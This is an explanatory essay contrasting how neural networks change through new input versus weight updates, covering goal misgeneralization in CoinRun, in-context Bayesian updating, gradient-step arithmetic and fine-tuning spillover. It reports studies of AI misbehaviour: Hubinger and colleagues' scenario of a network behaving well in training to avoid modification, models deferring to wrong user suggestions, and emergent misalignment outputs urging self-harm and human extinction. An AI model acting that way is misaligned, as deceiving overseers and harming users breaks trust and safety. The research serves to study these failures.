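# Two Senses of Further Experience for a Neural Network: New Evidence in Its Inputs and Changes to Its Weights

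## Two ways that more experience can change a trained network

Further experience can change a trained neural network's behaviour in two ways. New information can appear in the network's input while its weights stay the same, or further training can change the weights. People call both "learning". The difference matters most when a network does the wrong thing, because the two kinds of experience may not fix the same faults, and a fault that remains after one of them may give a clue to its cause.

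A neural network consists of many simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. Together, the weights determine how the network turns an input (such as an image or a passage of text) into an output (such as a label, the next word, or a move in a game). While processing an input, the network also computes many temporary values called activations, which, unlike the weights, depend on that input.

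Training sets a network's weights. A training algorithm scores the network's outputs with a number called the loss, which is high when the outputs are bad, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. For a large language model, the first round of training, called pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Fine-tuning is more training of the same kind on a network that already works. It may use a narrower set of examples, such as radiological images, or it may use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others.

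Running a trained network, unlike training it, leaves the weights fixed, and only the input and the activations vary. The network's context is everything in its input when it answers, including earlier observations and the conversation so far. A chatbot that uses a person's name ten messages after the person gives it can usually do so because the name is still in the context. If the earlier messages are removed, the chatbot no longer has the name, because the conversation didn't change its weights.

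A network with weights w takes an input x and computes an output y = f(x; w). New evidence changes x, while fine-tuning changes w. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers do both to keep a deployed model up to date, by fine-tuning it further and by connecting it to databases of recent facts that it can read as input.

### Beliefs and goals

Here, "belief" and "goal" are functional terms. They identify an internal state by the job it does and leave open whether the network is conscious of anything. A belief guides action by representing how things are, and a goal determines what the action is aimed at. In a chess program, the record of where the pieces stand serves as a belief, and the rule that scores positions by how close they are to a win serves as a goal.

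Philosophers call the difference "direction of fit". Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated it with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists include butter but the man bought margarine, the shopper made a mistake in what he bought, and the detective made one in what he wrote. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and desires are like the shopper's.

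Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, put the same contrast in terms of dispositions. A belief tends to disappear when the person has a perception that contradicts it, while a desire tends to endure when the person perceives that it is unmet, and it moves the person to bring about what they want. Someone who believes a door is shut and sees it open drops the belief, but someone who wants it shut still wants that after seeing it open, and gets up to close it.

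This account suits networks fairly well, because an experimenter can control what a network perceives and observe which states survive. But philosophers have criticized the account, and two of the difficulties also apply to networks. First, the account describes only how beliefs and desires tend to respond to contrary perceptions. Dogmatic beliefs outlast such perceptions, so survival alone does not prove that a state is a desire. Second, some states may act as both belief and desire. Ruth Millikan's example is the honeybee's dance. A bee that follows the dance acquires a single inner state that both represents where the nectar is and directs its flight, and there is no need to suppose a separate belief and desire behind it.

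Smith's test also relies entirely on perception, so it does not cover an outside process that rewrites the state directly, as training does with a network.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of the problem comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well trained agents handle levels they have not encountered. An agent here is a network that takes the screen image as input and picks moves. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact.

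In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated game levels. In every level, a coin sat at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places and tested the agents with their weights fixed. The agents still got past the obstacles and enemies competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

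Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what training rewarded. They contrast it with a failure of capability, where the agent dies or gets stuck. The reward was correct throughout, since no agent ever earned anything for reaching the wall.

The agent did not ignore the coin completely. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if it were invisible, and their agent hit it somewhat more often. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment but scored it differently. Their standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. They think the small gap plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.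 They also show the agent jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents went for the coin far more reliably at test time, and more randomisation helped further. But these were separate agents, each trained on its own mix of levels, so the result doesn't show how easy it would be to repair an agent that has already gone wrong. A little variety is also not always enough. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the same researchers varied the cheese's position over a wider and wider area, and the agents kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

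*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) partly explains why 2% matters so much. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, training stops at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible, and the coin is not at the end of the level in a share α of the training levels. A policy that ignores the coin loses at most 1 point on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no greater than ε, training can stop at that policy. For example, if ε is 0.03, moving the coin in 1% of levels would not be enough to rule the policy out. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible. Whether it happens depends on which policy the learning algorithm reaches more easily.

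### Two explanations of one run to the right

One natural description of the failed agent is that it has the right goal, getting the coin, but falsely believes the coin is at the end. Another is that it has the wrong goal, reaching the end, and perhaps no false belief. Both predict that the agent will run to the right on the training levels, because that is where the coin was. They also predict that it will run to the right on the test levels. An agent that wants the coin and believes it is at the end will run past a coin it fails to register, and an agent that wants to reach the end will run past any coin.

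Smith's test may not settle whether the disposition to run right is a desire or a false belief, because the agent may not perceive the coin. The disposition survives when the coin is on the screen but away from the end, as a desire would. But a network trained only on coins beside a wall may not pick out a coin anywhere else, even though the pixels include it. Langosco and colleagues introduce the failure this way, with an agent that might not recognise the coin in a new position. If that is what happened, the agent never had the perception that should have removed the false belief.

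They also looked inside the network, which has an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. Maps of which pixels most influence the critic showed that the end wall had a large influence, while the coin did only occasionally. The critic's estimates followed a location, but further tests of the agent's behaviour suggested that the actor had learned "move right" rather than "move to the wall". So even "it wants to reach the end" is a loose description, and an agent that simply runs right could be closer to Millikan's bee, with one state serving as both belief and goal.

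One can avoid all this by defining goals through behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well without further tuning. The model need not represent the goal internally or "desire" it. This definition is enough to identify a competent agent doing the wrong thing, but it can't distinguish a false belief from a wrong goal, because the two produce the same behaviour.

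### What "more experience" could mean

Asking whether more experience would correct the agent can mean two different things, and the answers can differ.

More experience might mean more observations for a network whose weights stay fixed. The CoinRun agent can't improve this way because its network receives one frame at a time and has no memory. Nothing carries over from one frame to the next, so the network is the same at the thousandth displaced coin as at the first. Its failure to improve is therefore weak evidence about whether a belief or a goal is at fault, since more observations could not have changed either.

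Shah and colleagues describe an agent with better evidence in its inputs. It has to visit coloured spheres in an order that it does not know at the start, and in training it shares the world with an expert bot that visits them in the correct order. At test time, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits them in a wrong order. The agent gets a negative reward for each wrong sphere, and its past reward is part of its input, but it keeps following the anti-expert. Perhaps its goal is to follow its partner, or perhaps it believes that the partner is reliable and never learned to revise that belief because its partner in training was an expert.

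The question might instead mean more training. Armstrong and colleagues tried a version of this with ACE, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. Their agent first explored 50 levels with displaced coins, without reward information. The algorithm then produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin, and a human could choose between them by looking at a pair of images. After 100,000 more time steps of training on the coin reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. This time, experience with displaced coins did change the agent's behaviour, by changing its weights. It is still unclear whether the extra training taught the network to recognise a coin anywhere, shifted its goal, or did both.

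### The distinction in 2019

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had already separated two routes of this kind in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They consider a trained network that searches for plans scoring well on some internal objective, and ask how the training objective could enter the network. In internalization, training adjusts the network's own objective until it robustly agrees with the training objective. In modeling, the network represents the training objective as part of its picture of the world, and its own objective may stay different. They link internalization to information that enters through training, as opposed to information that enters through the network's input. They credit the distinction between internalization and modeling to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

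They worried that a network might be deceptive. If it had a good model of what training rewards but a different objective of its own, it might behave well during training to avoid being modified, and stop once that threat had passed.

Training can change a network's beliefs as well as its goals, and input can produce what looks like a goal. Hubinger and colleagues note in a footnote that training can give a network information about the training objective that never becomes part of what the network aims at, such as an expectation about which tasks are likely to come up. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples in its context. In each one, the model had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before doing a sum. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked "What's 6?" before answering. Without changing any weights, the examples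 had produced something that looks like a goal, to ask at least one question first.

### Three claims to test

The broadest claim is that new input and training affect a network differently. The network processes new input with whatever procedures its current weights implement, and the input's direct effect lasts only while it remains in the context. Training changes the procedures themselves, and the change persists. For the CoinRun agent, this claim does little more than describe how the agent operates. It is less obvious for a system that keeps notes for itself or continues training while it works.

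A stronger claim is that fine-tuning changes both beliefs and goals without the model weighing any evidence. A rational change of belief depends on the evidence and on how likely that evidence would be if the belief were true or false, whereas a training step depends on the loss. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) ask why a few training steps that make a model more likely to name *Cowboy Carter* as Beyoncé's last studio album should count as a rational update of what it knows about her. They argue that predicting the next word seems to have little to do with revising beliefs. But they also point to a result in which language models being fine-tuned sometimes relied more on data that was informative for predicting later data, which looks at least a little like weighing evidence.

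The most important claim for diagnosis is that resistance to evidence and resistance to fine-tuning are separate signals. Resistance to evidence is how little a behaviour changes when contrary information appears in the input, and resistance to fine-tuning is how much training it takes to change the behaviour. Hase and colleagues already treat these as two things a developer might want: a model that resists fine-tuning meant to remove its safeguards, and a model that resists false claims from users in conversation. If the two always rose and fell together, measuring both would add nothing to measuring one. If they don't, a behaviour that persists despite every correction in the context but changes after a few training examples may have a different cause from one that changes after a single sentence of evidence but returns after long retraining.

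## How a network with fixed weights responds to evidence

A network can learn from its input while its weights stay fixed, but only if training has already built a procedure for doing so into those weights. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain how training on many different tasks produces such a procedure. The training algorithm repeats four steps:

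1. Clear the network's memory, so that nothing carries over from the previous round.
2. Pick a task at random. A task is a source of data, such as a coin with a particular chance of landing heads.
3. Generate a sequence from the task, such as a hundred tosses of that coin.
4. Have the network predict each item from the items before it, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the log loss.

The log loss of a prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to what came next. The algorithm never shows the network which task it picked, so the network can predict well only by inferring the task from the sequence so far.

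Suppose half the coins land heads 20% of the time and the other half 80%. Before the first toss, the best prediction for heads is 0.5. If the first toss is a head, the probability that the coin is an 80% coin rises from 0.5 to 0.8, because an 80% coin is four times as likely to land heads as a 20% coin. The best prediction for the second toss is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Any other output after a single head gives a higher loss on average, so training over many rounds pushes the network towards 0.68 without anyone having to program Bayes' rule into it.

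The general formula has the same structure. Writing τ for the task, the ideal prediction is

p(next | context) = Σ p(next | τ, context) × p(τ | context), summed over all tasks τ,

where p(τ | context) is proportional to p(context | τ) × p(τ). The prediction averages over what each task would produce next, and each task counts in proportion to its posterior probability given the context. Genewein and colleagues show that a network reaches the lowest possible average loss only if its predictions match this mixture. A real network gets close if it is flexible enough and training runs to convergence.

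After training, the weights hold the updating procedure and, implicitly, the prior (which tasks occur and how often), while the activations carry the posterior for the current input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this inference "amortized" because the network learns the rule once, during pre-training, and reuses it on each new input. When Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on coin tosses, the activations varied mainly along two directions. One tracked the number of tosses so far and the other the ratio of heads to tails, which together are all a Bayesian needs to know about the sequence.

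Experiments on other small problems give similar results. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that a Transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) trained on two families of regression problems made predictions that closely followed the exact Bayesian mixture of the two. Language models train on text from many unlabelled sources rather than on neatly sampled tasks, but a model that identifies the kind of text in its input will still predict the next word better. Genewein and colleagues expect such models to approach the Bayesian ideal as they improve, though limited data, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs can keep them from reaching it. They also consider this view compatible with accounts that describe in-context learning as a kind of gradient descent inside the network.

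### Equal predictions, unequal evidence

Now suppose the coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. After k heads in n tosses, the ideal prediction for the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is the fraction of heads after adding one extra head and one extra tail to the tosses observed.

Under Laplace's rule of succession, one head in two tosses gives a prediction of 2/4, and twenty heads in forty give 21/42. Both are 0.5, but one more head moves the first to 3/5, or 0.6, and the second only to 22/43, or about 0.51. An observer's response to new evidence can therefore reveal a difference that the current prediction doesn't show.

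Resistance to evidence can be correct, which makes it harder to diagnose a fault from it. A belief about a coin based on forty tosses should change much less after a new head than a belief based on two tosses. If a behaviour hardly changes when someone puts contrary information in the input, it may rest on a goal, a dogmatic belief, or a belief supported by a lot of earlier evidence.

### What context cannot do

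Bayes' rule multiplies each task's prior probability by how well the task fits the data, so a task with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the data are. Suppose the ideal predictor for the 20% and 80% coins sees tosses of a fair coin. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by four and each tail divides them by four, so only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails matters. With a fair coin, that difference tends to grow in size as the tosses continue. The predictor therefore spends most of its time nearly certain that it has one of the two coins in its prior, and even a million tosses don't correct the error.

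Genewein and colleagues apply this limit only to "substantially" new tasks, meaning those that require behaviour unlike that of any training task. A coin with a 37.2% chance of heads is not new in this sense to a network trained on coins across the full range of biases, even if that exact value never came up. It is hard to say which tasks would be substantially new to a large language model, because no one can write down its training distribution.

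They also describe a limit that applies when every task is familiar. They trained networks on coins of every bias, then tried to adapt them to a world containing only the 20% and 80% coins in equal numbers. No prefix placed before the tosses made the networks predict optimally, including prefixes tuned by gradient descent, and lengthening the prefix from 6 to 25 items did not help. More tosses can only narrow the posterior around a single value, whereas optimal prediction in this world requires two separate peaks. Retraining all the weights made the predictions optimal, as did LoRA, which fine-tunes a Transformer through small additions to its weight matrices. So for at least one simple task, fine-tuning can produce a state of belief that no prefix of the lengths they tried could.

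A model may still be able to do a task that never occurred in training if the task breaks down into parts that did. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, analyse a long task with zero prior probability, such as an office job that consists of extracting a field, converting a record and checking the result. The posterior probability of the whole task stays at zero whatever the evidence, but a model can carry out the familiar steps one after another, with the errors of each step adding up. Tong and colleagues assume that someone supplies the plan, so how a model might find one is a separate problem.

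Accumulating evidence also requires a memory, which the CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues lacked. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect of this lack in a task where evidence is plentiful. An agent has to name the item of clothing in a picture. If it guesses wrong, it loses a point and has to guess again on the same picture. On new pictures, the trained agent either gets the answer at once or gives the same wrong answer at every step. An agent that rules out its earlier wrong guesses does better on new pictures, although the two score equally well in training.

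Adding memory might not fix this agent. It had learned to label the training pictures correctly, so its first guess was right and it would have gained nothing by making a second, different one. Training rewards a network for using evidence only if the evidence resolves uncertainty that remains during training. This may also explain why the sphere-visiting agent of Shah and colleagues kept following its "anti-expert".

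### How much an answer is worth

Language models have access to everything in their context, so they could in principle weigh all of it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, do this with coin tosses. It distinguishes a belief's content, which is what the belief predicts now, from its weight, which is how many new observations that prediction is worth.

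To measure weight, they gave a model some evidence about a coin, added m new tosses, and asked for an estimate. Repeating this with different proportions of heads in the old evidence (π) and the new (κ), they fitted the line

estimate = c + a·π + S·κ.

Here a is how strongly the old evidence still counts, S is how strongly the new evidence counts, and m is the number of new tosses. The weight of the old evidence, measured in observations, is w = m·a/S. For an ideal observer with n old tosses, a = n/(n + m + 2) and S = m/(n + m + 2), so w is exactly n. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 0.78 and S is 0.20, and the old evidence counts as 64 observations. Because w is a ratio, it is still correct for a model that squeezes all its probabilities towards the middle.

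Li and colleagues presented the old evidence either as a record, which listed every outcome in order, or as a summary, which gave the number of heads and tails. An ideal observer would treat the two alike. Across the nine models, 64 observations counted as 20 to 53 when presented as a record and as 9 to 151 when presented as a summary, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. For the 397-billion-parameter model, the same summary counted as about 9 observations when the model was asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, and as 25 when it was asked for the chance of heads on the next toss.

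In a simpler comparison that needs no fitted line, Li and colleagues paired a record with a summary when a model's current estimates from the two agreed to within 0.02, then added the same sixteen tosses to each. In four of the six models they ran on their own machines, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far when the tosses followed the summary as when they followed the record. In a fifth, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record, and in the sixth, the two estimates moved alike.

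They propose that these models estimate the amount of evidence behind an answer from the text each time, rather than keeping a count. To test this, they hid the first 48 of 64 outcomes from the part of Llama-3.1-8B's computation that comes after the record, leaving the last 16 visible. The model had processed those 16 with the other 48 in view, so their activations could have kept a running tally. But the record's influence on the prediction fell to 34% of its earlier level, and its weight fell to 29%. In this model, the "posterior in the activations" therefore looks more like something the network recomputes for each answer than a stored total.

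Experiments with steering vectors partly support the same idea. A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add directly to a network's activations, without changing the input or the weights. In two models with 8 billion parameters, adding one shifted the prediction as much as a real difference between records would. After sixteen new tosses, at most a quarter of that shift remained, compared with over 40% of the shift from real records. In a 27-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, however, the shift from steering lasted at least as well as the shift from real records.

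Most of the problem disappears when models write the counts down. When three of the models reasoned in text before answering, they wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and computed a proportion. They then gave the 64 observations the weight of 58 to 67, whether these were presented as a record or a summary. If a model miscounted, its answer reflected the wrong count. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 weighed both forms at close to 64, though Claude Opus 5.5 used a short reasoning step that users can't switch off. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the corresponding record.

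Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar gain from reasoning on a harder problem. The models had to identify an invented protein from a series of experiments, and the prompt stated all the relevant probabilities. Without reasoning, the models ended up giving the true protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian did. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact posterior. When the researchers made the probabilities too complicated for an exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but made up the results. When given a Python environment, it ran the simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian.

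In both experiments, the strength of the evidence follows from numbers in the prompt. Reasoning helps less with real findings, which rarely come with such numbers. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models published results on drugs, genes and diseases one at a time and asked after each how likely a related hypothesis was. They then compared the size of each update with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. The slope of this comparison is 1 when updates are the right size and lower when they are too large. An open model answering without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less, but they still did so at high reasoning effort.

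Training the open model to state accurate probabilities raised its slope to 0.89. Fine-tuning changed how the model responded to evidence, as one would expect if the updating procedure is in the weights.

### Inputs that are not evidence

A change in the input does not always affect a network by giving it evidence. Any input alters the activations, and some inputs alter the output without bearing on what is true.

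Some of the prompts that Li and colleagues used told the model to assume a given probability of heads, the strongest of them regardless of any observations. When asked for the expected number of heads in a hundred tosses, no model revised the figure after sixteen contrary tosses. Keeping the figure is sensible if it was an instruction, but would be a serious mistake if it were a report about the coin. The models did not consistently distinguish instructions from reports. Of the six run locally, one also failed to revise a probability that a source had merely reported, and four revised the instructed probability when asked about the next toss.

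An instruction can still be evidence about which task the user has in mind. In the theory of Tong and colleagues, it counts as evidence to the extent that training paired it with some tasks more often than with others. Copying one instruction beside every example adds no evidence, so a model that became more confident with every copy would be responding to repetition. Independently worded instructions can each add some evidence.

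Cues about who is speaking are harder to classify. A reliable source deserves more trust, so "the calculator reports 137" and "the user thinks it's 137" can rationally have different effects. But under Bayes' rule, the source affects only the strength of the new evidence, and the model's prior odds should keep their full weight of 1. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured that weight on arithmetic problems and found values between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models they tested this way. At a weight of 0.4, prior odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the right answer count as only about 6 to 1. The models also gave their prior odds more weight when a suggestion came from a user than when the same value came from a tool, although the source of a suggestion has no bearing on how good the model's earlier opinion was.

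In separate trials, Kawada and Kellis also asked models only to check suggested answers. On logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong suggestions that they had correctly rejected in those trials. Someone who saw only the final answers might conclude that the suggestions had persuaded the models, or that the models couldn't tell the suggestions were wrong.

Soft prompts are the inputs least like evidence. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors, placed before the ordinary input, that gradient descent tunes to produce a desired output. The vectors need not correspond to any words or symbols. Genewein and colleagues took networks trained on coins of every kind and tried to make them predict a 20% coin as well as possible. They tested every sequence of six real tosses as a prefix and found that none was enough, but six tuned vectors were, because they pushed the activations into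 states that no six tosses could produce.

The same method also worked on an untrained Transformer with random weights. Although this network had no learned prior and no learned way of updating, six tuned vectors placed before the tosses brought it surprisingly close to the Bayesian optimum for the two-coin world. Its apparent knowledge of coins came from 1,000 steps of gradient descent on those input vectors, while its weights stayed fixed. Its performance worsened rapidly beyond fifty tosses, the length used in tuning. The method barely affected an untrained LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time.

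## What a gradient step does to beliefs and goals

Fine-tuning uses the same procedure that tunes a soft prompt, but it changes the weights and leaves the input alone. Each step runs the network on some training examples, computes the loss L, and changes every weight w by the rule

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w.

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The gradient ∂L/∂w is how fast the loss would rise if the weight w increased slightly while the other weights stayed the same.

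For a network with a single output y, the chain rule of calculus splits the gradient into two factors:

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂y × ∂y/∂w.

The first factor is how much the loss changes as the output changes, and it is the same for every weight. The second is how much this weight affects the output on this input. Suppose the loss is half the squared error, and the network outputs 0.9 where the target is 0.4. The first factor is then 0.5. If raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the output by 0.02, the second factor is 2, and the gradient is their product, 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.01.

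Neither factor depends on what the weight is for, so a weight that helps store a belief moves by the same rule as one that helps store a goal. A weight also moves if changing it would have improved the output, even if its current value didn't cause the error.

### Two agents with the same mistake

An invented agent shows the consequences in numbers. It has to go left or right to find a coin, and it goes right with probability sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where

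z = u(1 − 2p) + v.

Here p is the agent's credence that the coin is on the left, u is how much it values the coin, and v is how much it values the right-hand end for its own sake. The factor 1 − 2p is the agent's credence that the coin is on the right minus its credence that the coin is on the left.

The coin is on the left. Agent A wants only the coin but has a false belief about where it is (p = 0.1, u = 2, v = 0). Agent B has a fairly accurate belief but an odd goal, a strong liking for the right-hand end (p = 0.9, u = 2, v = 3.2). In both cases z = 1.6, so both agents go right 83% of the time.

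A and B respond differently to new evidence. Suppose both get a clue that is 81 times as likely if the coin is on the left as if it is on the right. A's odds on "left" go from 1:9 to 9:1, and its chance of going right falls to 17%. B's odds go from 9:1 to 729:1, but B still goes right 77% of the time because its goal is to reach the right-hand end.

Now suppose a trainer gives no clue and applies one gradient step towards "left" instead. The loss is −log(1 − sigmoid(z)), and its derivative with respect to z is sigmoid(z), which is 0.83 for both agents. The trainable parameters are u, v and the log-odds of the belief, λ = log(p/(1 − p)). They affect z as follows:

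∂z/∂u = 1 − 2p, ∂z/∂v = 1, ∂z/∂λ = −2u × p(1 − p).

These sensitivities are 0.8, 1 and −0.36 for A, and −0.8, 1 and −0.36 for B. A parameter's sensitivity determines both how far the parameter moves and how much each unit of movement changes z, so its contribution to the change in z is proportional to the square of its sensitivity. The squares are 0.64, 1 and 0.13 for both agents. To a first approximation, about 7% of the correction comes from changing the belief and 93% from changing the goals, whether the agent has a false belief or an odd goal.

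With a learning rate of 1, a single step has these effects:

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence that the coin is on the left (p) | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Value of the coin (u) | 2.00 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| Value of the right-hand end (v) | 0.00 | −0.83 | 3.20 | 2.37 |
| Chance of going right | 83% | 54% | 83% | 53% |

After the gradient step, Agent A behaves better but still wrongly believes the coin is on the right. It goes there less often mainly because the step damaged goals that were fine, making A care less about the coin and dislike the right-hand end. If A then sees a coin plainly on the right (p = 0.01), it goes there 62% of the time, compared with 88% before training.

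The 7% also depends on how the network stores the belief. Suppose it uses a parameter b, with λ = 5b. The agent believes, wants and does the same things as before, but the sensitivity to the belief parameter is five times as large and its square is 25 times as large, so the belief's share of the correction rises to about 66%. The share also depends on the training algorithm. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size, so on the first step all three parameters move equally far and the belief's share is about 17%.

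How far the belief moves also depends on what the agent wants, because u appears in ∂z/∂λ. An agent with no interest in the coin (u = 0) would not change its belief at all. An agent that avoids coins (p = 0.9, u = −2, v = 0) also goes right 83% of the time, because it correctly thinks the coin is on the left. The same training step lowers its credence from 0.90 to 0.87, which makes its belief less accurate. The clue multiplies an agent's odds by 81 whatever the agent wants. This difference bears on whether such training can count as rational updating.

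Real networks do not keep beliefs and goals in three separate parameters, and fine-tuning takes many steps on many examples. A training set that also included coins plainly on the right, with "right" as the correct answer, would push A's u and v back up. The example shows only that one correction can change both beliefs and goals, in proportions unrelated to the fault. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens in practice.

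### Why a correction reaches other situations

Agent A's trouble with the visible coin is a case of what Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, call fine-tuning spillover: a change in behaviour beyond the fine-tuning examples. The update rule predicts its size. After one small step on an input x, the output on another input x′ changes by approximately

−η × ∂L/∂y × (G(x) · G(x′)),

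where G(x) lists the sensitivities of the output on x to every weight, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. If the two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, the lesson carries over in full. If the product is zero, it doesn't carry over at all. For agent A, the two situations are so alike in this respect that z fell by 1.48 for the visible coin, slightly more than the 1.45 in the situation the trainer corrected.

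Awasthi and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much squared-error training on a few examples changes a model's outputs on other inputs. Up to a constant, the average squared change is at least (γ × R/σ)², where R is the size of the initial errors on the fine-tuning examples, σ is the greatest sensitivity of those examples' outputs to the weights, and γ measures how strongly the weight changes that affect the examples must also affect the other inputs. Unless γ is close to zero, fixing the errors on the examples also changes outputs elsewhere. Keeping the weights close to their old values doesn't prevent this, because the effect depends on the direction in which they move. The bound weakens as the number of examples grows, and the supporting experiments used only linear and simple non-linear models.

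### From preferences to opinions

For large language models, the evidence comes from fine-tuning them on one subject and testing them on others. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) tested whether training a model to prefer certain sports teams would also change its political opinions. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and another to name teams from coastal states. Each training set had fewer than a hundred examples, all with the same question. Both copies then answered nine political questions on a scale from 0 to 9.

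Fine-tuning changed the ratings a lot. The original model gave gay marriage 9 out of 9 with near certainty, while both fine-tuned models occasionally gave it 1. They also often gave 0 to the US immigration enforcement agency ICE, which the original rated 5. But the Southern model showed no sign of having become more conservative, nor the coastal one more liberal. The two models gave similar answers, and when they had to explain an unusual rating, they sometimes contradicted themselves or produced nonsense.

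Terry suggests that the training may just have taught the models to express opinions, or made them less coherent. Eight of the nine questions also ask how much the model supports something, and support is closer to a goal than to a belief. The experiment is therefore good evidence of spillover but poor evidence that a preference changed the models' beliefs about the world.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments in which the shifts did have a direction. After training on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers, GPT-4.1 moved right on topics such as criminal justice and the environment. Training on left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it left. Training on musical taste had similar effects. One version was trained on 100 conversations that expressed the tastes of a conservative country-music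 fan. When asked open questions about social groups, it included unprompted extreme content in 51% of its answers, compared with 0% for the original model.

Some of this looks like shallow word association. Models with right-leaning training also came to prefer right turns at a fork, clockwise stirring and the starboard side of a ship, but not east over west.

Their work on food safety bears more directly on factual belief. After training on pseudoscientific answers to 100 questions, GPT-4.1 became more credulous about every other subject they tested, including history, the weather and pet care. Its score for pushing back on prompts from users with dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.10. Even training on accurate answers, rewritten in the tone of a wellness magazine, lowered the score to 0.58. But a model that agrees when a user says blocked chakras cause diabetes may have acquired either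 that belief or the aim of agreeing with users. The model trained on pseudoscience also lost 16 percentage points on a school mathematics test, so some of the change could be general damage.

Graham and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with context by showing the original model five of the training examples in its input. On new economics questions, the examples produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other subjects, they tended to move the model in the same direction as fine-tuning but less far, and sometimes hardly at all. The gap between the two methods was largest for extreme answers that safety training would normally suppress.

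### From stated views and facts to conduct

Training on opinions may change a model's behaviour more easily than training on facts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compares the two, in part by fine-tuning models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views. The models' answers shifted most on direct political questions and less on more distantly related ones, but their behaviour also changed on a separate task that measured gender bias.

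The other part used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on generated documents that all presuppose a chosen claim, so that the model treats the claim as true. The documents concerned factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Training on them changed the sentiment of the models' answers to directly related questions, but did not change the models' answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on later tasks.

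In these cases, the effects of implanting facts stayed local, while the effects of training on stated views spread further. This difference may be partly due to format, since the views came in conversations and the facts in documents, and format can affect how far a change spreads. How firmly a model holds a fact implanted this way is a separate question.

### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case of spillover, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these answers: the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for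 wiping out humanity.

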